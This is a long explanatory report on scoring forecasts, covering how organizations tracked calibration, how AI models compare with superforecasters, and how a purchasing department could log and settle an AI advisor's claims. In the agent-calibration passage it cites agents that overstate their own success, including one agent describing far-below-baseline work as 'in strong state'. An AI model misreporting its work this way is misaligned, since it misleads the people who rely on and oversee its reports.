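At Open Philanthropy, the same person typically chose what to predict, gave the probability and later judged the outcome. Prieto worried that people might unknowingly choose events that are easy to predict or score ambiguous results in their own favor. Readers can't tell from the published figures how often either happened. To find out, a second person would have to judge a sample of the same predictions, as the two Canadian experts did with their sample of 50.

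Some predictions left a lot of room for this. One gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, and the person who investigates a grant also writes up its renewal. Another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work was "very good" after two years.

Having outsiders settle the claims would avoid the conflict of interest, but Prieto's slides list several reasons this is difficult. Much of the information is confidential, outsiders would need long conversations with staff to understand the claims, and too many questions could damage relations with grantees. The Canadian experts had an easier job because they could follow wars and alliances without asking the analysts who made the forecasts.

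### GiveWell's missing analyses

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends grants, had long followed up individual forecasts but had never examined them as a group. In 2023 it put them into a database. Of 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, 198 had outcomes, according to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Events that researchers thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than forecast, and events they thought likely happened somewhat less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. GiveWell describes this as slight pessimism about unlikely events and slight optimism about likely ones. Both are forms of overconfidence, because the forecasts were too far from 50%.

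GiveWell thought the larger lesson was about forecasts it could not settle. In January 2022 it made a grant for water chlorination dispensers. It forecast a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness would be at least "6x to 8x cash", meaning six to eight times that of giving people money directly. When April 2023 came, GiveWell had too little new data to update the estimate.

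GiveWell says it can still check the forecast once it finishes the analysis. But the forecast included a date, so checking it later tests a different claim. The threshold is also a range, so an estimate of seven times cash would not settle whether the forecast was correct. GiveWell could have set a single threshold in advance and decided how to score the forecast if there was no new estimate by the deadline, but it would still have been judging the forecast by its own later estimate.

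GiveWell also concluded that it and its partners were often too optimistic about timelines. Delays can make a forecast wrong and also keep it from being settled, so the scorecard's 198 settled forecasts may include too many from projects that ran on time. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that researchers gave their own trials an average 72% chance of closing on time, but only 13% did. Their Brier score was 0.52, about twice as bad as always forecasting 50%.

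### What the organizations changed

| | Canadian intelligence unit | Open Philanthropy | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settled the claims | Two experts from outside the division | Usually the person who made the prediction | GiveWell itself |
| Share settled | 1,562 of 2,315 forecasts (67%) had a number and a clear outcome | 743 of 1,345 due (55%) | 198 of 660 made (30%) |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.217 | Not published |
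| Response | Proposed remapping | Personal calibration charts, work on missing end dates | Yearly reviews, training, outside forecasts |

The shares are not directly comparable, because GiveWell's 660 forecasts include some that were not yet due. The scores also cannot show whether people are lenient when they settle their own claims. The organization with outside experts scored far better, but its analysts also answered very different questions and put much more effort into them.

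Open Philanthropy gave its staff charts of their own calibration, but according to Prieto's slides, their predictions did not seem to be getting more accurate. Some staff doubted that predictions were worth writing, since they had little connection to decisions. GiveWell planned to repeat its review every year, train its researchers and post some forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site where outsiders could add their own. Mandel and Barnes suggested that an agency could apply their remapping before publishing a report, but did not say the Canadian unit had done so. None of the three organizations has shown that scoring its predictions led to better decisions.

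### What carries over to an AI advisor

Logging predictions should be much easier with an AI advisor. Prieto could not make busy staff switch to new software or spend long on their predictions. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports Barnes's observation that Canadian analysts were reluctant to give numbers, partly because they thought such uncertain events were hard to quantify. An AI advisor can give a probability for every claim, and software can save it automatically. If the department asks for a probability on every order, the advisor also can't limit its predictions to the easy ones.

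An AI advisor can also make far more predictions. A purchasing advisor that rates 300 open orders every Monday would take ten weeks to pass Open Philanthropy's total of 2,850. But many of those would be repeated ratings of the same order, and ten ratings that share one outcome are much weaker evidence of calibration than ratings of ten different orders.

Open Philanthropy had 487 overdue predictions waiting for someone to judge the outcomes, and an advisor that makes ten times as many claims could create a backlog ten times as long. A department with a dock scanner can settle most claims automatically, but a team that asks for advice on acquisitions or lawsuits still needs people to judge whether the claims came true.

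The direction of the errors may not carry over to AI advisors. Canadian analysts were underconfident, while GiveWell's researchers and probably Open Philanthropy's were overconfident. The suggested causes, such as pressure from skeptical officials, concern people and their working conditions. The Canadian study could pool almost seven years of forecasts from one small team. A vendor may replace an AI model within months, and a scorecard covering several years would then mix the records of several advisors.

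## How well calibrated are current AI models?

Researchers have tested AI models in forecasting tournaments, where nobody knows the answers yet, and on other questions and tasks where the model also estimates its chance of being right. In the tournaments, the best AI systems now score about as well as the best people. On the other questions and tasks, results range from nearly calibrated models to one that predicted it would solve six in ten problems but solved one in ten.

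### Scoring forecasts before anyone knows the answer

The organizers of a forecasting tournament publish questions, such as whether OpenAI will file to list its shares before March 15, 2026, and rules for settling them. Participants submit probabilities before the deadline, and the organizers score them once the answers are known. Nobody can look up the answers when forecasting, and a model can't have seen them in its training data.

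Today's tournaments owe much to the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Mellers's team, which won the US government's forecasting contest in the early 2010s. The project scored thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate ones superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, now sells their forecasts.

ForecastBench applies the method to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, it is the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these "market questions", participants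 see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The price works as a probability.

The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024. AI systems have mostly answered later questions, so ForecastBench has to correct for difficulty. For the data questions, it estimates difficulty from how well other forecasters did. For market questions, it uses the market's own error. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, set out the formula from ForecastBench's public code:

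$$\text{Index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{C + B_{\text{forecaster}} - B_{\text{market}}}\right)$$

Here $B_{\text{forecaster}}$ and $B_{\text{market}}$ are the Brier scores of the forecaster and the market on the questions the forecaster answered. $C$ is the market's average Brier score over all settled market questions. A higher index is better, and always forecasting 50% gives an index of about 50.

The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 settled market questions, beating the market's 0.1003 by 0.0173. Their index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed, because the pool of questions had become harder and $C$ had risen by more than a third, to 0.0769. Comparing an AI system's August index with the superforecasters' April index will therefore give the wrong answer.

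### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that several AI systems had probably matched the accuracy of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them into a final forecast. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

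Good Judgment replied a week later with *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the question, but its objections deserve an answer. It complains that the human baseline has been frozen since 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

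An earlier article, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, warned about provisional scores. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only data questions and adds a model after about ten days. By mid-April, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved. Models at the top of an early ranking are there partly by luck, so we should expect some to fall. By July, however, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, so AI's lead on data questions no longer depended on one or two early scores.

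The objection that models copy market prices is harder to answer. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who always copied the price shown would have an index of 70.9, and that three quarters of the leaderboard's entries did no better. ForecastBench's own simple models, which have no search tools, had a median index of 68.1 when the prompt included the price and 51.5, barely better than chance, when it didn't.

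Copying the market price can't explain Cassi's result, though. Cassi scored 76.6 on the index for market questions, and even a forecaster who copied the newer price from the day the forecasts were due would have scored 72.3. The superforecasters had also seen a price, so the comparison between them and Cassi is fair in that respect. The evidence that either beats the market is weaker. Each passes a significance test on its own, but Dominus tested 527 forecasters, and none clearly beats the market after a correction for that many tests.

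The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the frozen baseline. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, or "bots", in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, both groups answered the same 99 questions. Wilson (2026) reported the newest results on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
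|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The data are consistent with a modest lead for either side, but not with a gap as large as those of 2025.

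Opinion has shifted with the results. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

The bot team in these contests combines ten systems built for forecasting, whereas a purchasing department usually has one general model and a prompt. In summer 2026, people still had the four best individual scores. A good total score also does not prove good calibration, which other studies have tested more directly.

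### Stated confidence on questions with known answers

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Every question had four options, and the model had to pick one and give a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right. The questions covered mathematics, spatial puzzles, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. When a model refused to answer, the researchers counted it as a random guess at 25%, because leaving refusals out would have favored models that refuse the hard questions.

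The table shows some of the results. The last column, calculated for this report from each model's share of correct answers, is the Brier score the model would get if it gave the same answers but always stated that share as its confidence.

| | Answers correct | Brier score | Score from always stating that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
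| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini gets more answers right, while Claude's probabilities better separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They would therefore be more helpful to a user deciding which answers to double-check. Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities were no better than assigning every answer the same probability, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were much worse.

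Newer models usually scored better, but not always. Each new version of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet improved on the one before, with Opus improving from 0.191 to 0.103 over two new versions. But Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, had the worst score of all 15. It is a small model, and within each generation the larger model did better. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did slightly worse at high effort, scoring 0.121.

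The errors went in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the "unknowable" questions, the better models tended to give 25% as their confidence but were right much more often, which suggests that the wrong options were easier to rule out than the researchers intended. The human comparison used only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question.

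*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on a task closer to office work. Sánchez wrote a folder of fictional finance and insurance documents and asked the models 41 questions about them, such as whether a fund's rules allowed it to buy more of a security. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole folder, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

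Given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence in every answer at 90 or more. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Given the whole folder, it rated 118 of 123 answers at 90 or more, and 81.4% of those were right. Only one of the five answers it rated below 90 was right, so a rating below 90 was a useful but rare warning.

Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. When it had to search the whole folder, its answers at 90 or above had an average confidence of 93.5, and 88.9% of them were right. Only about 65% of its answers with confidence in the 80s were right, whether or not it had to search the whole folder.

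Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers from the full folder had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but this figure depends heavily on the grading. The grading software compared each answer with a list of accepted wordings, and marked "$8.4M" wrong if the list had only "$8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers marked wrong. Two of the 41 questions were also faulty. Sánchez declines to rank the models because most differences between them were within sampling error.

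### Chances of success on long tasks

The largest calibration gaps appear when a model predicts whether it will finish a difficult piece of work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each problem on August 12, 2026, then worked on them until September 1. The researchers removed 13 problems, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs.

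| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's probabilities implied about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving a probability of 50%. When the score is split by the rows of the table, about 0.27 of it comes from miscalibration.

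The model's stated probabilities were still of some use for ranking the problems. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A mathematician could use the probabilities to decide where to start, but not to predict how many problems the model would solve.

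There were only nine successes, and they were not independent, because one argument solved two related problems and another solved three. The request may also have encouraged inflated estimates. If the model would otherwise have rated fewer than 100 suitable problems at 50% or more, it could complete the list only by overrating others. The study also can't show how the model behaves when it is free to give low estimates, such as 10%.

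AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, are often overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Asking an agent to look for bugs in the work, instead of asking whether it had succeeded, gave the best calibration. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates from a standard review afterward, even though the reviewer had more information. The difference was not always significant.

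In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five models searched for answers to hard research questions and stated their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of confidence had an AUROC above 0.60, probably because the models keep changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts included at least one such change, so a confidence of 70% at the fifth step often referred to an approach that the model later dropped.

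The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks and the ways of asking differed. AUROC measures only discrimination, so the 0.85 doesn't show that the agents were well calibrated.

Agents can also sound confident without giving a number. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, quotes an agent that described its work as "in strong state" when its average result was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method it was supposed to improve on. A manager might well act on such a remark, even though nobody can score it for calibration.

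### Why one correction does not fit all

Two of these studies tested slightly different versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the full folder of documents, its most confident answers were right 17 percentage points less often than stated. On the mathematical problems, the gap was 51 points. A correction learned from the documents would have lowered its average forecast for the mathematical problems from 62% to 45%, but the true rate was 10%.

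An error of that size can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, express freight costs $3,000 and is worth buying when the chance of a $10,000 delay exceeds 30%. Buyers who corrected the advisor's 62% to 45% would still pay for it. If only 10% of those orders would have come late, the buyers would be spending $3,000 each time to avoid an expected loss of about $1,000. If the advisor said 98% and the true figure was 81%, its overconfidence would not change the decision, because both figures are above 30%.

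Most of these models were overconfident, but Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on its multiple-choice questions, and ECMWF's AI weather model was overconfident on some variables and underconfident on others. A department that lowered every stated probability as a precaution would therefore make some advisors' calibration worse.

Unlike some forecasting systems, a purchasing advisor also has no market price to draw on when it predicts whether a foundry will deliver late. ForecastBench's simple models lost nearly all their skill on market questions when they had no market price. The advisor has supplier files instead, but nobody outside the department has measured how much they improve its forecasts.

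Buyers also ask conditional questions, which the tournaments mostly leave out. One example is "If we move this order to the second foundry, will it arrive on time?", asked before the department has decided whether to move the order. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasts. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and were working on a new test. Until someone measures that improvement, a high place on a forecasting leaderboard is weak evidence that an advisor's answers to conditional questions deserve as much trust as its ordinary forecasts.

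## How is advice turned into claims that can be scored?

To find out how much its supplier files help the advisor, a purchasing department has to log the advisor's claims itself. But advisors tend to write paragraphs, not lists of claims. On Monday, February 1, the purchasing advisor might write:

> The foundry delivered its last three orders late, by nine days on average. Order 4471, for 600 castings due on March 12, will probably be late as well. If you move half of it to the second foundry, that half should arrive on time. The second foundry charges 8% more, which is a fair price for reliability. Demand for pumps should stay strong.

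A buyer can act on this, but nobody can score it yet. It mixes facts, predictions and an opinion, and it gives no probabilities.

### From a paragraph to log entries

The department separates the statements, sorts them by kind and asks the advisor for a probability for each one that can be settled.

| Part of the advice | Kind | Claim in the log | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three orders late | Checkable fact | The foundry's last three orders arrived late, by nine days on average | 98% |
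| Order 4471 late | Prediction | If the order stays unchanged, the full 600 castings will not have passed the dock scanner by March 16 | 75% |
| Half arrives on time | Prediction conditional on a decision | If the department orders 300 castings from the second foundry by February 5, all 300 will have passed the scanner by March 16 | 85% |
| 8% more | Checkable fact | The second foundry's quote is 8% above the current contract price | 99% |
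| A fair price | Value judgment | None | None |
| Strong demand | Vague prediction | Customers will order at least 1,000 pumps from March through May | 60% |

A prediction of "strong" demand could describe almost any outcome, so the department asks the advisor to restate it with a number and a date. The advisor should do this itself, because if a buyer picks the threshold, the advisor's probability may refer to a different claim.

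The statement that 8% is a fair price for reliability can't be scored against later events, because it depends on how much a delay would cost and how much risk the company will accept. It still belongs in the stored text, since it may be why the buyer followed the advice.

The department can settle the conditional prediction only if it places the second order; otherwise the claim is void rather than false. The plain prediction about order 4471 also has an unstated condition. If the buyer moves half of the order, 600 castings will never arrive from the first foundry, and a literal reading would count the order as late. The log entry therefore includes the condition "if the order stays unchanged".

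Facts and predictions need to be scored separately. Suppose the advisor states 100 facts at 99% confidence and gets them all right, for a Brier score of 0.0001, and makes 100 predictions that score 0.25. The combined score would be about 0.125, which looks respectable even though the predictions were no better than always saying 50%.

How finely to split a sentence is less obvious. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) points out that splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but one could also extract "California exists". For the log, it makes sense to split a sentence where one part could turn out true and another false. If 12 pallets travel on one truck, 12 separate claims about their arrival would add almost no evidence beyond a single claim.

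Each claim must also keep enough context to make sense on its own. Metropolitansky and Larson test this by asking whether the missing context would change the verdict. "The foundry will be late" fails because it doesn't say which order will be late, so someone could score it against the wrong one.

### Fixing the settlement rule

A settlement rule needs a threshold, a deadline and a source of truth, all fixed before anyone knows the outcome. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 forecasting questions that AI agents wrote with such rules. One asked whether Bulgaria would have at least eight F-16 Block 70 aircraft "physically arrive in-country" by the end of 2025 UTC. The wording excludes aircraft that Bulgaria had bought but not yet received. A rule for deliveries of castings needs the same care,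 because a supplier may call an order "delivered" when it leaves the foundry.

The source chosen to settle a claim may not provide the answer. An expert who tried to settle 100 of the questions by hand could not settle three of them. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and for the other two, the source named in the question didn't publish the figure. The department should name a backup source, such as the signed delivery note, and say when a claim becomes void.

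The rule also has to allow for measurement error. *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) logged a robot's predictions, including where an object would end up after a push. Random variation in the contact moved the object by about 3.4 centimeters, so with a tolerance of 2.5 centimeters even an accurate model would fail about half the time. Similarly, if dock workers often scan goods the day after the truck arrives, a rule with no grace period would record punctual orders as late.

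Li and colleagues also recommend settling each claim by the outcome that the decision depends on. A buyer worried that the production line will stop needs to know when the full quantity will arrive, so the first pallet's arrival shouldn't settle the claim.

### Asking for a number or translating words

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the advisor to state one in the same answer as its advice. The buyer then sees the same number that the department later scores.

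If the advisor writes only prose, software can send a follow-up prompt for the probabilities before the outcome is known. But the buyer may have acted on the word "probably" without seeing a follow-up answer such as "75%", so the log should record whether the buyer saw the word or the number.

Asking after the outcome is much riskier, because the advisor may already have the answer. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), which compares AI forecasts with those of finance chiefs, restricts the model to information from the date of each human forecast. Without such limits, a model may partly recall the outcome from its training data. One company's delivery dates are unlikely to be in that data, but after the deliveries they will be in the supplier files that the advisor reads. The model may also have changed. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses a model with openly available weights partly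 because companies update or retire the models they offer online, which can make it impossible to question the same version again.

People have long had trouble translating words into numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe this case in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, where they also measure how much accuracy is lost on a coarse scale. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, on 380 questions, each to the middle of its category.

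| Scale after rounding | Median rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Median rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases with unequal ranges (US intelligence, 2015) | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three confidence levels | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two categories | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Rounding reduced the best forecasters' accuracy the most because their original forecasts were more accurate. If a forecaster gives a claim a 98% chance and it proves true, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.0004. With only three confidence levels, the 98% becomes 83.3% and the squared gap rises to 0.028, about 70 times as large. The 2015 scale does better than seven equal ranges, probably because it keeps narrow categories for chances of at most 5% and at least 95%.

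These figures understate how much is lost by using words instead of numbers. The forecasters had given numbers, so Friedman and colleagues knew which category each forecast belonged in. They note that when somebody writes "high confidence", readers can't reliably tell whether it means 70% or 90%. The forecasters were people, so the losses for an AI advisor could be larger or smaller.

A fixed list of seven phrases may be almost as good as numbers for an average forecaster, if the forecaster uses the list when making the claim. Alan Barnes's Canadian analysts worked this way. A department that has only old advice with words such as "likely" can decide how to translate those words before looking at the outcomes, but it should score those entries separately.

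### What each entry should record

The fields below are cheap to save when the advisor makes a claim and hard to recover a year later.

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Full advice and the claim taken from it | Checking whether the extraction changed the meaning |
| Times of the claim, decision and deadline | Comparing short and long horizons; measuring the blind period between decision and outcome |
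| Stated probability and how the department got it | Computing calibration; comparing ways of asking |
| Settlement rule and source of truth | Repeating the settlement later |
| Model version and settings | Comparing the advisor before and after an update |
| Prompt and documents supplied | Rerunning the question; telling missing information from poor judgment |
| Kind of claim and topic | Keeping separate scorecards; allowing for changes in the case mix |
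| Stakes, in dollars | Seeing whether errors fall on the expensive decisions |
| Supplier's late-delivery rate last year | Comparing the advisor with a simple baseline |
| Reason the claim was selected | Correcting for claims left out of the log |
| Whether people followed the advice, and what they did | Setting apart outcomes that the decision may have changed |
| Outcome, date, and who or what settled it | Auditing the settlements |

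The documents matter because more information doesn't always help. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that recent news sometimes improved language models' forecasts and sometimes worsened them, for example when a model gave too much weight to a rumor. If the advisor overrates the chance of a delay, the department can ask it again without last week's emails and see whether the probability changes.

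The stakes matter because calibration can vary with importance, as it did for the Canadian analysts.

The log should also keep the model's raw reply. In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) first limited replies to 500 tokens (short pieces of text). The limit cut off one model's answers, and the test software treated them as refusals to recommend anything. Barbieri and colleagues raised the limit and now record whether each reply was complete. If they had kept only the processed answers, they might have concluded that the model was cautious.

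### Choosing claims by rule

If staff log the claims that interest them, they will probably choose dramatic warnings. A log full of claims at 80% and 90% can't show whether orders given a 10% chance of being late are late one time in ten, yet buyers rely on that 10% whenever they decide not to call a supplier. Staff who dislike the advisor may also log its mistakes, and those who bought it may log its successes.

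Metropolitansky and Larson try to extract every claim that can be verified, without judging which are "check-worthy", because they consider that judgment subjective. ForecastBench has a stricter rule for its software-generated questions. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?*, they all come from fixed templates. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record on October 28, 2025.

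A purchasing department could use the template "Will order N be late?" for every open order. It could score only the first probability given for each order, so that the same outcome isn't counted many times. If that still leaves too many outcomes to check, it could log all orders above a certain value and a random sample of the rest.

Selecting questions by a rule makes the selection predictable, but the questions may still be repetitive or easy. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a plan announced by a large institution would happen within three months almost always resolved as "no". An advisor that had learned only to distrust announcements would score very well on a log full of these questions.

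### AI systems that extract and settle claims

A department that gets hundreds of paragraphs a week will want software to pick out the claims. Metropolitansky and Larson built a program called Claimify to do this, using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It removes opinions, looks for ambiguity and splits what is left into separate claims. If a sentence such as "They will update the policy next year" remains ambiguous in context, the program sets the whole sentence aside.

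Researchers tested Claimify, a program that extracts claims from text, on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The source text supported 99% of the extracted claims, and the claims covered 87.6% of the checkable pieces of information. This work is difficult for people too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the three people who labeled the sentences was 0.44 in their first practice round and 0.72 in the final one.

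*DEER* (2025), a later benchmark for AI-written expert reports, had a similar result. Its checking process covered about 91% of the verifiable claims. Both tests mainly concern factual statements, and predictions may be harder because the software also has to find the deadline.

The evidence on predictions comes from two small trials with older models. One of them, *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract predictions from a 2021 essay about the future of AI. It judged 23 of the model's 29 predictions valid, compared with 33 found by hand. The model merged separate predictions and invented deadlines, such as adding "by 2030" to the essay's statement that China's leaders had moved up their timeline for annexing Taiwan. It also gave a verdict on a prediction about 2030, five years too early.

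In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used AI models to extract and score predictions from an article by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The software matched 10 of the 14 predictions that human readers had found and gave seven of those ten the same score as the humans. GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions from the same article, depending on the run. Newer models would probably do better, but a department can avoid most of the problem by having the advisor write its log entries along with its advice.

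There is better evidence on how well AI can settle claims. Bosse and colleagues gave each of their 1,499 questions to three AI agents with web access, all running on Gemini 3 Pro, and used a fourth, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to break ties. On 100 questions that an expert also settled by hand, the system made four errors. It gave two wrong answers, one in each direction, and answered two questions that it should have declared void. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

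A few wrong answers can do a lot of damage among very confident claims. If the system reverses a fraction $e$ of the outcomes at random, a group of claims of which a share $q$ is true will appear to have the share

$$q(1-e) + (1-q)e.$$

If $e$ is 2%, the rate of wrong answers in that sample, claims that are true 99% of the time appear true only 97% of the time. The apparent failure rate is three times the real one, so a perfectly calibrated advisor looks overconfident. For claims that are true half the time, the errors cancel out.

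The errors may not be random, though. The agents had trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they relied on web searches, and finding no report of an event doesn't show that it didn't happen. They could also treat a web page's current text as evidence of what it had said months earlier.

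The settling system therefore needs access to the source of truth. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three AI judges to find faulty statements, with and without the source material. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty statements caught and the share of sound ones left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, which still leaves many errors. Claims that the dock scanner can settle don't need an AI judge.

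For claims that do need judgment, people can check a random sample by hand. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes to settle a question, so the sample of 100 took about 22 hours, and all 1,499 would have taken about 325. The department should also check claims on which the AI agents disagree, as they did on 131 questions in that study. Checking only the disagreements would miss errors that all the agents share.

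### Four designs and how far they have got

Forethought's reliability tracker is still a proposal, with only early prototypes. Its ratings could show, for example, that someone is reliable on one topic but overpromises on another. For vague claims, Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible interpretations. Where people dispute the truth, users could choose which sources to trust. Forethought estimates that the tracker would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. It only briefly suggests a version for use inside organizations, which it hopes would also reduce office politics. Unlike with a public figure, the department can ask an AI advisor what a vague claim means before the outcome is known.

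Barbieri and colleagues audit recommendations, which are neither true nor false, by turning each one into an order and checking whether an investor could sensibly carry it out. For example, if a broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 or part of $1,000 in an order, an investor with $900 would pay $2.50 in fees for one order but $5 for two $450 orders, so splitting the order fails the audit. On deliberately difficult scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 53%. Explaining the rules in words barely helped, but giving the models the results of the fee calculations raised their pass rates to 100% and 99%.

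The audit has run on real model output, but only in fixed test scenarios. It doesn't score whether the investments later did well. A purchasing department could use similar checks before moving half an order to the second foundry, such as whether it is an approved supplier and accepts orders as small as 300.

DreamLedger has run in simulations and on a real robot arm, but not in an organization. It logs each prediction the robot relies on, along with a rule for deciding whether it came true, and applies that rule when the robot's sensors show what happened. Before relying on a new prediction, the robot checks how often earlier ones were right in similar conditions. If there are fewer than 25 settled cases, it uses the record for a broader group of cases. When the record is poor, the robot takes another look or relies on a shorter prediction.

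In one simulated test with extra obstacles, the robot relied on 53% fewer failed predictions than without the long-term record. It also reached its goal less often, in 29% of attempts compared with 39%, because it spent more time looking. A buyer who double-checks every doubtful claim could lose time in a similar way. On the real arm, Li and colleagues could reconstruct all 1,062 uses of a prediction from the log.

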